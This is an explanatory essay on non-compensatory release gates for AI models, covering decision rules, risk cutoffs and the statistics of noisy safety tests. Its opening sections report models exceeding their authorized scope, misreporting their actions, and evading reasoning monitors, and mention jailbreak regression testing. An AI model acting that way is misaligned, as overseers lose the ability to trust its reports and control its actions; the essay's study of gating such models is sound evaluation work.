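# Non-compensatory release gates in AI development and their side effects

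## What a release gate is and what makes it non-compensatory

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The model was expected to be a major improvement on its predecessor, especially at working without human help. But in internal testing it went beyond its assigned tasks and gave misleading accounts of what it had done, as Gangwar reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

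A release gate is a test or set of tests that an AI model must pass before its developer releases it. Under a compensatory rule, a good score on one measure can make up for a bad score on another, so a very capable model can be released despite a weaker safety result. Under a non-compensatory rule, a model that fails the safety test isn't released, however good it is at writing code or proving theorems.

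### From training to release

Training gives a developer many versions of a model to choose from. The developer first trains a large network to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions, carry out tasks and refuse certain requests, saving copies along the way. Changes to the later training produce copies that differ in skill and conduct. The developer proposes one copy, called the candidate, to replace a released model, called the incumbent. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the incumbent was GPT-6 Astra, released only weeks earlier.

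A company's staff usually use a candidate model before any customer does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, when it runs in sandboxes (computing environments closed off from outside systems); internal deployment, when the company's own staff use it; and external deployment. A gate can only prevent what comes after it, so its place in this sequence matters. Fortune (2026) reported that a model OpenAI had never released played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No test at the point of release could have stopped that attack. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now also runs a blocking evaluation before internal use, which is a gate in the same sense, one stage earlier.

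The tests fall into two broad groups. Capability tests measure how well the model does useful work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, against 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Safety tests measure what could go wrong. In one, OpenAI gave each model a difficult or impossible task and checked whether it went beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

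OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists several ways to study a model's behavior, including fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which investigators try to provoke bad behavior. Alignment is the extent to which a model does what its developers and users intend. Fixed tests are the easiest of these methods to turn into a gate because they produce a number that developers can compare with a threshold.

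After the tests, someone has to decide whether to release the model. Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a limit. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Because people apply the gate, they can set aside even a strict one. A recorded decision to release a model despite a failed gate is called a waiver. Outsiders learn about the tests mostly from the system card, the company's report on a model's safety tests, published at release.

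### Two models, two rules

Suppose a company has two candidates and scores each from 0 to 100 on capability and on safety.

| | Capability | Safety | Equally weighted average | Safety minimum of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 95 | 87.5 | passes |
| Model B | 95 | 85 | 90 | fails |

If the company releases the model with the higher average score, it releases B. B scores 10 points lower than A on safety but 15 points higher on capability, so the gain outweighs the loss when the two measures count equally. If the company instead requires a safety score of at least 90, it can release only A. B would fail this requirement even if its capability score rose from 95 to 100.

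Giving safety more weight could lead the company to the same choice in this example, but the rule would still be compensatory. With 60% of the weight on safety, the two models tie at 89, and with 70%, A wins by 90.5 to 88. But at the 70% weighting, a third model with 100 on capability and 89 on safety would score 92.3 and beat A, even though it falls short of the safety minimum. A heavier safety weight increases the capability needed to offset a safety failure, but a sufficiently capable model may still offset it. With a safety minimum, a model that falls short is rejected however capable it is.

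This only holds for models below the threshold. A model that scores 95 on capability and 91 on safety would pass, as A does, and the gate doesn't rank the two. The company may well prefer the more capable one, trading away 4 points of safety. A company can therefore have a non-compensatory gate and still make compensatory choices among the models that pass.

Whether a gate is non-compensatory also depends on what counts as a single measure. If the safety score of 95 is itself an average over twenty tests, a very bad result on one test can be offset by good results on the other nineteen. The gate is then compensatory within safety, even though high capability still can't make up for a low safety score.

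### Fixed minimums and comparisons with the incumbent

The minimum of 90 is an absolute gate because it compares the candidate with a fixed value. A relative gate compares the candidate with the incumbent and usually allows the candidate to be worse by some margin. A candidate can pass either gate and fail the other. With a margin of 2 points and an incumbent that scores 86 on safety, a candidate needs 84, so model B passes the relative gate but fails the absolute one. If the incumbent scores 98, a candidate needs 96, and model A fails the relative gate despite scoring well above 90.

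A regression, a term from software engineering, is a measure on which the candidate does worse than the incumbent. It can be in capability as well as safety. If the incumbent scored 85 on capability, model A's 80 would be a regression too. Developers find regressions by rerunning a fixed set of tests, called a regression suite, on every candidate. OpenAI did something similar when it reused jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check whether GPT-6 Astra resisted them. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what its training should make it refuse.

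Relative results are easier to get than absolute ones because nobody has to decide how safe is safe enough. Most of the findings in OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra are comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behavior. This is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't establish whether the number of flags is low enough to pass an absolute gate.

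A regression blocks a release only if the company has set a gate on that measure and the drop exceeds the allowed margin. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor. The model was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read for signs of misconduct, and it evaded those monitors in some adversarial tests. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously, and it released the model.

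### Two ways for a gate to be wrong

A test score is an estimate of how a model will behave in use, so a gate can make the wrong decision. It can block a safe model, for example because a faulty grader marked harmless answers as failures, or pass an unsafe one, perhaps because the tests never covered the situation in which it misbehaves.

Only a better test can reduce both errors at once. With a given test, guarding against one makes the other more likely. For example, raising the safety minimum from 90 to 96 would catch some unsafe models that now pass, but it would also block model A, which may be safe.

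The two errors also differ in how likely anyone is to notice them. An unsafe model that passes may eventually cause incidents, which the company can trace back and use to tighten the gate. When a safe model fails, usually nobody finds out how it would have done, because customers never use it. A company that learns only from visible mistakes will probably see more reasons to tighten its gates than to loosen them. Commercial pressure favors looser gates, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

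### Capability, safeguards and behavior

A model can fail a safety test in at least three ways: it may be capable of something dangerous, its protections against misuse may be too weak, or it may misbehave without anyone directing it to. A company can set a limit on each, and a model can be well within one limit and far outside another.

A limit on dangerous capability concerns what the model could help someone do if it refused nothing. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should measure this on a "pre-mitigation" version, which answers every request it can. More capability is worse under such a limit, so capability and safety can't be contrasted as neatly as in the two-model example. Skill at finding software flaws can help both defenders and attackers, so the same test result can count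 both for and against a model.

In the early years of such testing, the case for releasing a model rested mainly on this limit. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written when models were starting to max out the standard tests, describes the industry's simple argument that a model must be safe if it can't do dangerous things. Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expected the argument to shift toward whether countermeasures were good enough to contain a model that could do such things.

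In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company responded by expanding its safety testing and pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The model turned out to meet the threshold. Given suitable tools, it could break into many well-defended systems by discovering flaws that nobody had reported and writing working attacks for them, with no need for human direction at every stage. OpenAI released it on September 3 with stronger protections. Meeting this kind of threshold triggers stricter requirements but does not ban release.

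A model that reaches a capability threshold must meet minimum requirements for safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the lower of its two thresholds, High, until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires such safeguards during development. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring. Developers judge them by testing the "post-mitigation" model, the version users would get. Bowen and colleagues warn that these tests give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.

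How much safeguards matter depends on what the model can do. Bowen and colleagues think a model with no dangerous capabilities may be acceptable to release even if it refuses poorly, though they would take the poor refusals as a sign that more capable successors need better protection. A model that has dangerous capabilities but refuses reliably may be fit for release through the company's own servers, with restrictions. Publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the model) would be unsafe, because anyone who has them can train the refusals away. A model that has dangerous capabilities and complies with dangerous requests needs stronger safeguards before any release. So whether a model passes can depend on how the company plans to release it.

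A minimum can also apply to the model's own behavior when an ordinary user gives it an ordinary task, with no attacker involved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on alignment, which includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving users, and a separate chapter on dangerous capabilities. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on behavior, doing worse than its predecessor in one evaluation on staying within its authorized scope and another on reporting its actions. Better defenses against hackers would not have improved either result.

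Safeguards and behavior are not entirely separate. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned actions whenever outside users have it use tools, which is a safeguard against the model itself. A company could argue that somewhat worse behavior is tolerable if the monitor is good enough. That argument would let one safety measure compensate for another, and its strength would depend on how well the monitor works on a model that may be getting better at evading it.

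### Why a company might want such a rule

Some harms are just as serious however useful a model is elsewhere. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, its better mathematics does not help that customer. Setting a minimum in advance also spares a company from working out the trade-off in the week of a launch, when a rival may have just released something, and gives outsiders a commitment they can check. But a fixed minimum might have side effects. Developers who know the test may train toward it, deliberately or not, without improving what it is supposed to measure. If people cannot argue that a model's strengths outweigh a failure, they may argue instead about what the test covers and where to set the minimum. The company can also keep using a failed model internally, while its customers stay with the current model, which may be worse in other ways.

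## The decision rules and their logic

A safety minimum is one way to stop capability from making up for poor safety. A company could also rank candidates by safety and use capability only to break ties, or reject any candidate that fails on one measure, however well it does on the others. These rules can lead to different releases from the same test results, and some have consequences that the people adopting them would probably not expect.

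### The formulas

Write s(x) for the safety score of a candidate x, and c(x) for its capability score. The standard compensatory rule is the weighted sum. The company calculates

V(x) = w · s(x) + (1 − w) · c(x)

for each candidate and releases the one with the highest V. The weight on safety, w, lies between 0 and 1. The ratio w / (1 − w) is an exchange rate: the number of capability points that offset the loss of one safety point. At equal weights the rate is 1, and at w = 0.9 it is 9.

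Under a conjunctive rule, the company releases x only if every measure reaches its own minimum:

s(x) ≥ m and c(x) ≥ n

A single safety gate is a conjunctive rule in which only safety has a minimum. A conjunctive rule doesn't rank the candidates that pass, so if several do, the company needs a second rule for choosing among them, such as taking the most capable.

A strict lexicographic rule works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Candidate x beats candidate y if

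s(x) > s(y), or s(x) = s(y) and c(x) > c(y)

Because test scores are imprecise, a company might prefer to ignore small differences in safety. Under a lexicographic rule with a tolerance of k points, x beats y if

s(x) > s(y) + k, or |s(x) − s(y)| ≤ k and c(x) > c(y)

The veto rule needs more machinery, and it is easier to follow after an example of the simpler ones.

### Four candidates

Suppose a company has four candidates and a safety minimum of 93.

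| Candidate | Safety | Capability | Equally weighted average | Safety minimum of 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 96 | 70 | 83 | passes |
| Q | 94 | 82 | 88 | passes |
| R | 93.5 | 90 | 91.75 | passes |
| S | 88 | 97 | 92.5 | fails |

If the company uses the equally weighted average, it releases S. If it applies the safety minimum and then takes the most capable candidate that passes, it releases R. Under the strict lexicographic rule, it releases P, which has the highest safety score and the lowest capability.

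A company using the weighted sum could also end up with R or P by putting more weight on safety. R overtakes S once w exceeds 0.56, and P overtakes R at about 0.89. But no weight leads to Q, because any weight high enough to put Q ahead of R also puts P ahead of Q. With a minimum of 94, the company would release Q, so a minimum can lead to a choice that no weighted sum would produce.

*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes the same order of steps for a system that controls how a generative AI model responds to requests. The system first rules out responses whose catastrophic risk exceeds a ceiling, then ranks the rest by less serious problems, such as refusing a harmless request. If every response exceeds the ceiling, the system chooses the least risky one and leaves the ceiling unchanged. The nearest equivalent for a release is to keep the incumbent when every candidate fails.

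### Ties and tolerances

The problem with the strict lexicographic rule is that capability matters only when two candidates have exactly the same safety score, which practically never happens if scores are continuous. A candidate with 93.51 on safety and 40 on capability would beat one with 93.50 on safety and 90 on capability.

Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, give the example of a house buyer who cares most about price. Very few people would turn down a much better neighborhood to save a few dollars. A company could round its safety scores to whole points to make ties common, but a trivial difference would still decide the outcome whenever two scores fell on either side of a rounding boundary.

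A tolerance seems like the natural fix. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) describes an employer who values intelligence far more than experience but knows that intelligence scores aren't perfectly reliable. If two applicants differ by more than 3 IQ points, the employer hires the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one. Tversky notes that such a rule is particularly appealing when the main measure is noisy, and safety scores are noisy.

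But the rule can produce a cycle. Take a tolerance of 1 point and three models with (safety, capability) scores of (90.0, 50), (89.2, 60) and (88.4, 70). The second model beats the first because it is more capable and only 0.8 points less safe, which is within the tolerance. The third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third because it is 1.6 points safer, which exceeds the tolerance. Each model loses to one of the others, so none is best.

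If the company compares two of the models and then compares the winner with the remaining one, the last model to enter always wins. The order of the comparisons therefore determines which model is released, even though it has nothing to do with the models' quality. Similarly, a company that compares each candidate only with the incumbent could move from the first model to the second and then the third, losing more safety in total than its tolerance allows in any single step.

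Tversky tested whether people choose this way. He offered students pairs of gambles from a series of five, in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He expected them to overlook small differences in the odds and choose the larger prize, but to notice the odds when the gambles were far apart. One participant chose the larger prize at least 75% of the time between neighboring gambles, but chose the better odds 85% of the time between the two ends of the series. Six of the eight participants made circular choices of this kind. When Tversky asked one of them whether choosing this way might lead to cycles, the participant said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

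This doesn't show that cycles are common, because Tversky had picked the eight from a group of 18 for showing signs of the pattern in a first session. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) recount in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that his statistical conclusion remained controversial. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered his data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argue that unambiguous evidence of cycles is still lacking. However this dispute about human behavior is resolved, a company that writes the tolerance rule into its release policy will get cycles whenever its candidates have the wrong spacing.

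The spacing between the odds also mattered in the experiments. Tversky gave another 36 students three versions of the gambles. Thirteen showed the circular pattern on the original set, but only 6 did when the steps in the odds were twice as large. Candidates from one training run may well resemble the original gambles, with many small differences in safety, so the problem probably matters in practice.

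Manzini and Mariotti suggest avoiding this problem by comparing all the candidates at once. The company finds the highest safety score, drops every candidate that falls short of it by more than the tolerance, and then chooses among the rest on capability. In the example, the top score is 90.0, so the company drops the third model and releases the second.

This gives an answer even when the pairwise comparisons form a cycle, but the answer depends on which models are in the set. If the company leaves out the first model, the third is again within a point of the highest score, and it wins. Someone who favored the third model could therefore secure its release by withdrawing the first. An absolute gate avoids this because whether a model reaches 89 doesn't depend on the other models.

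### Vetoes

Bernard Roy and his colleagues at the consultancy SEMA devised the first ELECTRE method in the 1960s, after they had trouble using a weighted sum in a real decision about which new activities firms should take up. The methods compare options by something like a vote with vetoes. *A theoretical look at ELECTRE TRI-nB and related sorting models* (2020) states the principle that option x outranks option y if x is at least as good on a sufficiently important set of measures and is not unacceptably worse on any measure.

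The first part of the test is concordance, C, which is the total weight of the measures on which x is at least as good as y, with some allowance for small differences. The second part is discordance, D, which has a separate value for each measure. D is 0 while x's shortfall on that measure is small, and rises to 1 when the shortfall reaches the veto threshold. *Preference Incorporation into Many-Objective Optimization* (2021) states that a shortfall above the veto threshold defeats the claim that x is at least as good as y, regardless of concordance.

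The version known as ELECTRE III has a gray area below the veto. *Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* (2025) gives a formula for the credibility of the claim that x outranks y:

credibility = C × the product of (1 − D) / (1 − C) over every measure on which D exceeds C

If D does not exceed C on any measure, the credibility equals C. The decision maker accepts the claim if its credibility reaches a chosen level, commonly between 0.5 and 1.

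A company can turn this into something like an absolute gate by comparing each candidate with a fixed profile, as the related ELECTRE-Tri method does. In that setting, the veto threshold is the largest shortfall from the profile that the decision maker tolerates, according to *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026).

Suppose the profile is 93 on safety and 80 on capability, safety has 40% of the weight, and the company requires a credibility of at least 0.5. Safety discordance starts at a shortfall of 1 point and reaches a full veto at 5. A candidate with 90 on safety and 97 on capability gets C = 0.6 from capability alone. Its safety shortfall of 3 points gives D = 0.5, which is less than C, so its credibility stays at 0.6 and it passes. With 89 on safety, D would be 0.75, the credibility would fall to 0.6 × 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.375, and the candidate would fail.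 Candidate S, with 88 on safety, would reach the full veto and have a credibility of 0.

Descriptions of ELECTRE III differ on whether it is compensatory. *Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* calls it non-compensatory, while *A theoretical look at ELECTRE TRI-nB and related sorting models* calls its credibility index "locally compensatory". Both descriptions fit the example, in which good capability can offset a safety shortfall of 3 points but not one of 5. Capability above the profile's 80 adds nothing more to C. A company that wants some flexibility near the minimum but none far below it might choose such a rule, though it would have to set and defend several more numbers.

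### Why no weight is large enough

For a fixed list of candidates with different safety scores, a weighted sum with a large enough weight on safety can make the same choice as a strict lexicographic rule. With the four candidates above, any safety weight over 0.89 selects P. But a new pair of candidates, closer together on safety and further apart on capability, would need a larger weight.

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. It can be a weighted sum or any other formula. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued utility function can represent lexicographic order over all pairs of real-number scores, so the difficulty goes beyond finding the right weight.

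To see why, suppose there were such a function, u. For every safety score r, (r, 1) is better than (r, 0), so u(r, 1) is greater than u(r, 0), and the interval between them contains a fraction. The interval for a higher safety score lies entirely above the interval for a lower one, so each score would have its own fraction. That is impossible, because safety scores can be any real number and there are more real numbers than fractions.

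Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, shows that a lexicographic ordering can be represented by r + εs, where r is the first score, s is the second, and ε is an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number. Giving safety absolute priority therefore means giving capability an infinitesimal weight.

A company can still use a lexicographic rule, since real tests produce scores in finite steps. If safety is scored in steps of 0.1 and capability runs from 0 to 100, any exchange rate above 1,000 capability points per safety point gives exactly the same results as the rule. That exchange rate may be a better argument against the rule than the theorem is, because few people who say that safety comes first would agree to it.

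Lexicographic order has no utility function because it isn't continuous. Continuity requires that very small changes to two options don't reverse a clear preference between them. A candidate with 93.5 on safety and 90 on capability clearly beats one with 93.5 and 40. But if the second gains even a millionth of a point on safety, it wins.

A related axiom applies to decisions under risk. Martin Smith explains it in *How to Model Lexical Priority*: if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the best outcome is a more useful model with no disaster, the middle one is the current model with no disaster, and the worst is a disaster. Someone who gives absolute priority to avoiding disaster would reject every gamble that includes any chance of it, so for that person no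 gamble is exactly as good as keeping the current model. Smith doesn't think this is obviously a mistake. Many people would say that no probability could justify risking something terrible for a minor benefit.

A conjunctive rule also has a sudden jump, at the minimum, but the position of the minimum implies a price. Suppose a company maximizes capability subject to s(x) ≥ m. If it can vary its models smoothly, and each extra point of safety costs at least as much capability as the last, then the best available model maximizes

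c(x) + λ · (s(x) − m)

for some λ. This number, the shadow price, is the amount of capability the company gives up for each extra point of safety it demands. With only four candidates the price moves in jumps, and a choice may have no such price at all: no λ favors Q, although Q is the best choice at a minimum of 94. Lowering the minimum from 93 to 88 would let the company release S in place of R and gain 7 points of capability, while raising it to 94 would cost 8. Among these candidates, a company that chooses R is behaving as if a point of safety were worth somewhere between 1.27 and 8 points of capability.

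The amount of capability given up per point of safety also changes with the candidates. If the next two models scored (94, 60) and (92.9, 99), the same minimum of 93 would mean giving up 39 points of capability for 1.1 points of safety, a rate of about 35. Perhaps that is still right, but a company that sets its minimum once and never calculates the rate won't know. With a fixed weight, it would know the rate but not how safe its next model would be.

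### The objection from risk

The examples so far treat safety as a known score. In practice, a company has to decide whether to release a system that has some probability of causing serious harm, and some philosophers have argued that absolute priorities work badly under this kind of uncertainty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers an act that would do a lot of good but might violate an absolute prohibition, and identifies three possible policies for such cases.

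The first policy is to forbid an act if there is any chance of a violation. Nearly every act carries some chance of one, so this policy forbids almost everything. A company that refused to accept any probability of serious harm could never release a model, however useful.

Giving the harm infinite weight doesn't help to compare risks either. Martin Smith imagines a doctor choosing among three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease but have probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 of killing the patient. The third is obviously the best choice. But infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so all three drugs count as equally bad.

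He takes up one reply, which is to list deaths and lesser harms separately rather than add them together. The doctor can then prefer the smallest risk of death. But if deaths always come first, a one-in-a-billion difference in that risk still outweighs any number of lesser harms, just as a tiny difference in safety did under the strict lexicographic rule. So this approach also needs a threshold below which a risk is small enough to ignore.

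The second policy on Huemer's list applies the prohibition only when a violation is certain. Since almost nothing is certain, the prohibition would hardly ever apply. The third policy lets benefits justify the act only if the probability of a violation is below some cutoff. This is the closest of the three to how a release gate works.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raised a problem for probability cutoffs, which Tarsney sets out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers on separate paths are each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a rescuer can stop each avalanche only by shooting the skier. It would be right to shoot a deliberate killer but absolutely wrong to shoot someone who is oblivious. For each skier, the probability of innocence is just below the cutoff, so the rescuer may shoot either one, whether or not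 the other is shot. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is above the cutoff, so the rescuer may not shoot both.

### A series of releases

A company that releases models regularly is in the same position. Suppose it refuses any release with more than a 1% chance of serious harm. If each of its models has a 0.9% chance, every release passes. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one serious harm over n releases is 1 − 0.991ⁿ, which is about 1.8% for two releases and 17% for twenty. If the cutoff expresses a principle that the company must never knowingly run more than a 1% risk of such harm, the company violates that principle even though each release follows the rule.

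Treating the risks as independent may overstate the total. If all twenty models have the same hidden flaw, for example because they share training data, then either all of them are dangerous or none is, and the total risk could stay close to 0.9%. Incidents with early models may also help the company fix later ones. But unless the risks overlap almost completely, the total will exceed the cutoff.

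The company could apply the cutoff to the whole series. To keep the total risk at 1% over twenty independent releases, it would have to limit each one to about 0.05%. Huemer considers this reply for criminal trials, where any court system that convicts enough people will almost certainly punish someone innocent. Even if courts convicted only when the probability of innocence was a thousand times smaller than the cutoff, the total risk would exceed the cutoff over millions of trials. The rule would also have to specify whose acts count toward the total. If other people's acts count, one jury's convictions raise the standard of proof for all other juries. If they don't, a juror who has served before may need stronger evidence than a first-time juror on the same jury. AI companies would likewise have to decide whether to count their rivals' releases.

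Another reply is to limit the risk to each person instead of the total risk, but Huemer shows that this can lead to terrible choices. With a limit of 10% per person, a soldier may not run a 10.1% risk of killing one innocent person, but may destroy one of ten cities chosen at random, because each inhabitant faces only a 10% risk. Similarly, a model that gives dangerous advice to one user in a million might pass a strict limit on individual risk, but with a billion users it would give such advice to about a thousand people.

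Tarsney defends cutoffs by arguing that each separate choice only has to meet the cutoff on its own. He admits that this has an odd result. The rescuer may kill both skiers with one bullet if shooting them separately is also possible, but not if a single bullet for both is the only option. Similarly, two models might pass if a company could release them separately, but could fail if they only worked as a pair.

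Tarsney also answers the complaint that any cutoff is arbitrary, using stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In the simplest cases, keeping to an absolute duty dominates the more attractive alternative once the alternative has a 50% or greater chance of violating the duty. Tarsney recognizes that this threshold is far too lenient for serious harms, since a judge shouldn't accept a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. The argument also doesn't help a company choose between cutoffs of 1% and 0.1%.

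Huemer prefers to give up infinite weight. If a harm that is sure to happen has a finite weight W, then a probability p of that harm has weight p × W. Suppose the harm counts for 10,000 units and a release is worth 100. A 0.9% risk then counts for 90, so the release is worthwhile. Twenty such releases bring benefits of 2,000 against expected harms of 1,800, so they are also worthwhile together. W can be large enough that benefits outweigh the harm only in extreme cases.

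This is a strong argument against the view that safety matters infinitely more than usefulness, but it is much weaker against a company that gives safety a finite weight and uses a minimum because it can't estimate p and W well enough to rely on the calculation. The company doesn't need to claim that its cutoff marks a moral boundary, and it can lower the cutoff as the risks of its releases add up.

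### Reasons to use a strict rule anyway

No agreed figure exists for how much useful coding work would offset a serious cyberattack. If plausible values of that figure, W, range from 1,000 to 100,000 units, a 0.9% risk of an attack amounts to an expected loss of between 9 and 900 units, and a release worth 100 units could be clearly right or clearly wrong.

The weighted sum has the same problem, though less obviously, because its result depends on the scales. If the company marked capability out of 50 instead of 100, the average for S would be 68.25 and the average for R would be 69.25. R would then win, although neither model had changed. A safety minimum gives the same result whichever capability scale is used. ELECTRE's vetoes have a similar advantage. *An Overview of ELECTRE Methods and their Recent Extensions* lists as a characteristic feature of these methods that they don't need a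 common scale for performance on different measures.

The company still has to choose the minimum, and because the minimum has a shadow price, that choice puts a value on capability even if nobody calculates it. But people can discuss the minimum in terms of the harm. Deciding how often an agent may delete files it should have left alone is hard, but probably easier than deciding how much better at mathematics it would have to be to make up for those deletions.

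A second reason is that the people who estimate a model's benefits often want to release it. By the time the test results arrive, the company has paid for the training, and a rival may be about to launch. With 60% of the weight on safety, R scores 92.1 and S scores 91.6. If the team overrates S's capability by 2 points, S moves ahead. Under the safety minimum, exaggerating its capability would not help. The team would have to overrate its safety by 5 points, lower the minimum or ask for a waiver. Colleagues are more likely to notice any of these.

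That protection depends on setting the minimum before anyone sees the results. The rule is hardly a commitment if management can rewrite it at any time, but making it permanent would preserve early mistakes, including a minimum that turns out to be far too strict or too lax. One compromise is to let the company change the minimum only for future candidates. A mistaken minimum could then still delay a good model, but the company could correct it for later ones.

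Finally, a minimum is easy to audit. An outsider checking a weighted sum needs every score, every weight and the method for putting the scores on a common scale, and people can always dispute the weights. One failed measure is enough to show that a company has broken a conjunctive rule. A candidate that fails will still fail if the company adds tests or raises a minimum, so the auditor doesn't need to recheck it. But the auditor can confirm only that the company followed the rule, not that the safety score predicts harm, so a company can pass the audit with a poor test.

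## How a gate decides from noisy tests

A company has to apply any release rule to estimates, because nobody knows a model's true failure rate. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of a certain kind of request. On a test of 500 such requests, it will fail 10 times on average, but anything from 4 to 16 failures (0.8% to 3.2%) would be unremarkable. A gate that allows at most 2.5% would block this model about one time in five, even though its true rate meets the requirement. Halving the range of likely results takes four times as many requests.

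### False alarms across many tests

A gate is more likely to block a sound model by chance when the model has to pass many tests. Suppose a company runs 40 independent safety tests, blocks any model that fails one, and sets each test so that a sound model fails it 5% of the time. The chance that a sound model passes all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the company blocks it about 87% of the time. Real tests overlap, since a model that refuses one set of dangerous requests will tend to refuse similar ones, so the true figure would probably be lower than 87%. It would still be well above 5% unless the tests all measured nearly the same thing.

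The usual fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the tests. Each of the 40 tests then raises a false alarm 0.125% of the time, and the chance of at least one false alarm stays just under 5%. But each test needs much stronger evidence to block a model, so more bad models get through.

In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) measured this effect in a simulation. Their candidate dropped 2.2 points on one measure, where the limit was 2, and was better on all the others. The gate had 512 examples for each measure and blocked the candidate only if it found a significant drop. It released the harmful candidate 92.7% of the time with one measure, and 99.7% of the time with 32 measures and the correction for 32 tests.

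### What a perfect score rules out

Many safety tests find no failures. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. So a model with no failures in 300 trials could still have a true rate of about 1%, which would mean about 100,000 failures over ten million uses. The real number may be far smaller, but the test can't rule out 100,000. To be equally confident of no more than 100 failures over the same number of uses, the company would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

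*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to public safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score puts the failure rate below 0.57%. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would still get a perfect score 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. For a harm that occurs in 1% of requests, 299 prompts are enough. Kaur concludes that current tests are adequate for common harms and several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

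These figures hold only if every prompt is a separate piece of evidence. Test writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the rest. If 300 prompts come in 12 families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they carry about as much information as 88 independent prompts. The upper bound then rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test with 9,089 real user queries and found that the tests covered a narrow range of text, clearly different from the user queries, though real attacks might resemble the tests more closely.

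For rare harms, a better attack may provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. Suppose a skilled team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the team can't break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts in a fixed test, without a failure, to provide equally strong evidence that its failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the team also broke safe models 90% of the time, failing to break a model wouldn't change the odds. To know these rates, a company has to try the attack on models whose safety it already knows.

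A company also does not have to use 5% as its standard. Kaur bases the required evidence on how bad each of the two possible errors would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the evidence should shift the odds toward safety by a factor of 100. Meeting that standard takes 915 prompts without a failure when distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and about 92,000 when distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005%.

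### Regressions that the test misses

A relative gate compares two noisy estimates. Suppose the incumbent fails on 2% of requests and the candidate on 3%, and the company tests each on 500 prompts. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the chance error, is about 1 percentage point, as large as the true increase. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the company would call the increase significant only if the measured difference were more than about 1.6 points, which happens about one time in four.

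So the company would find no significant regression in about three out of four such comparisons, even though the candidate fails 50% more often than the incumbent. Over ten million uses, the candidate would produce 100,000 more failures. The company would need to test each model on about 3,000 prompts to detect this difference 80% of the time.

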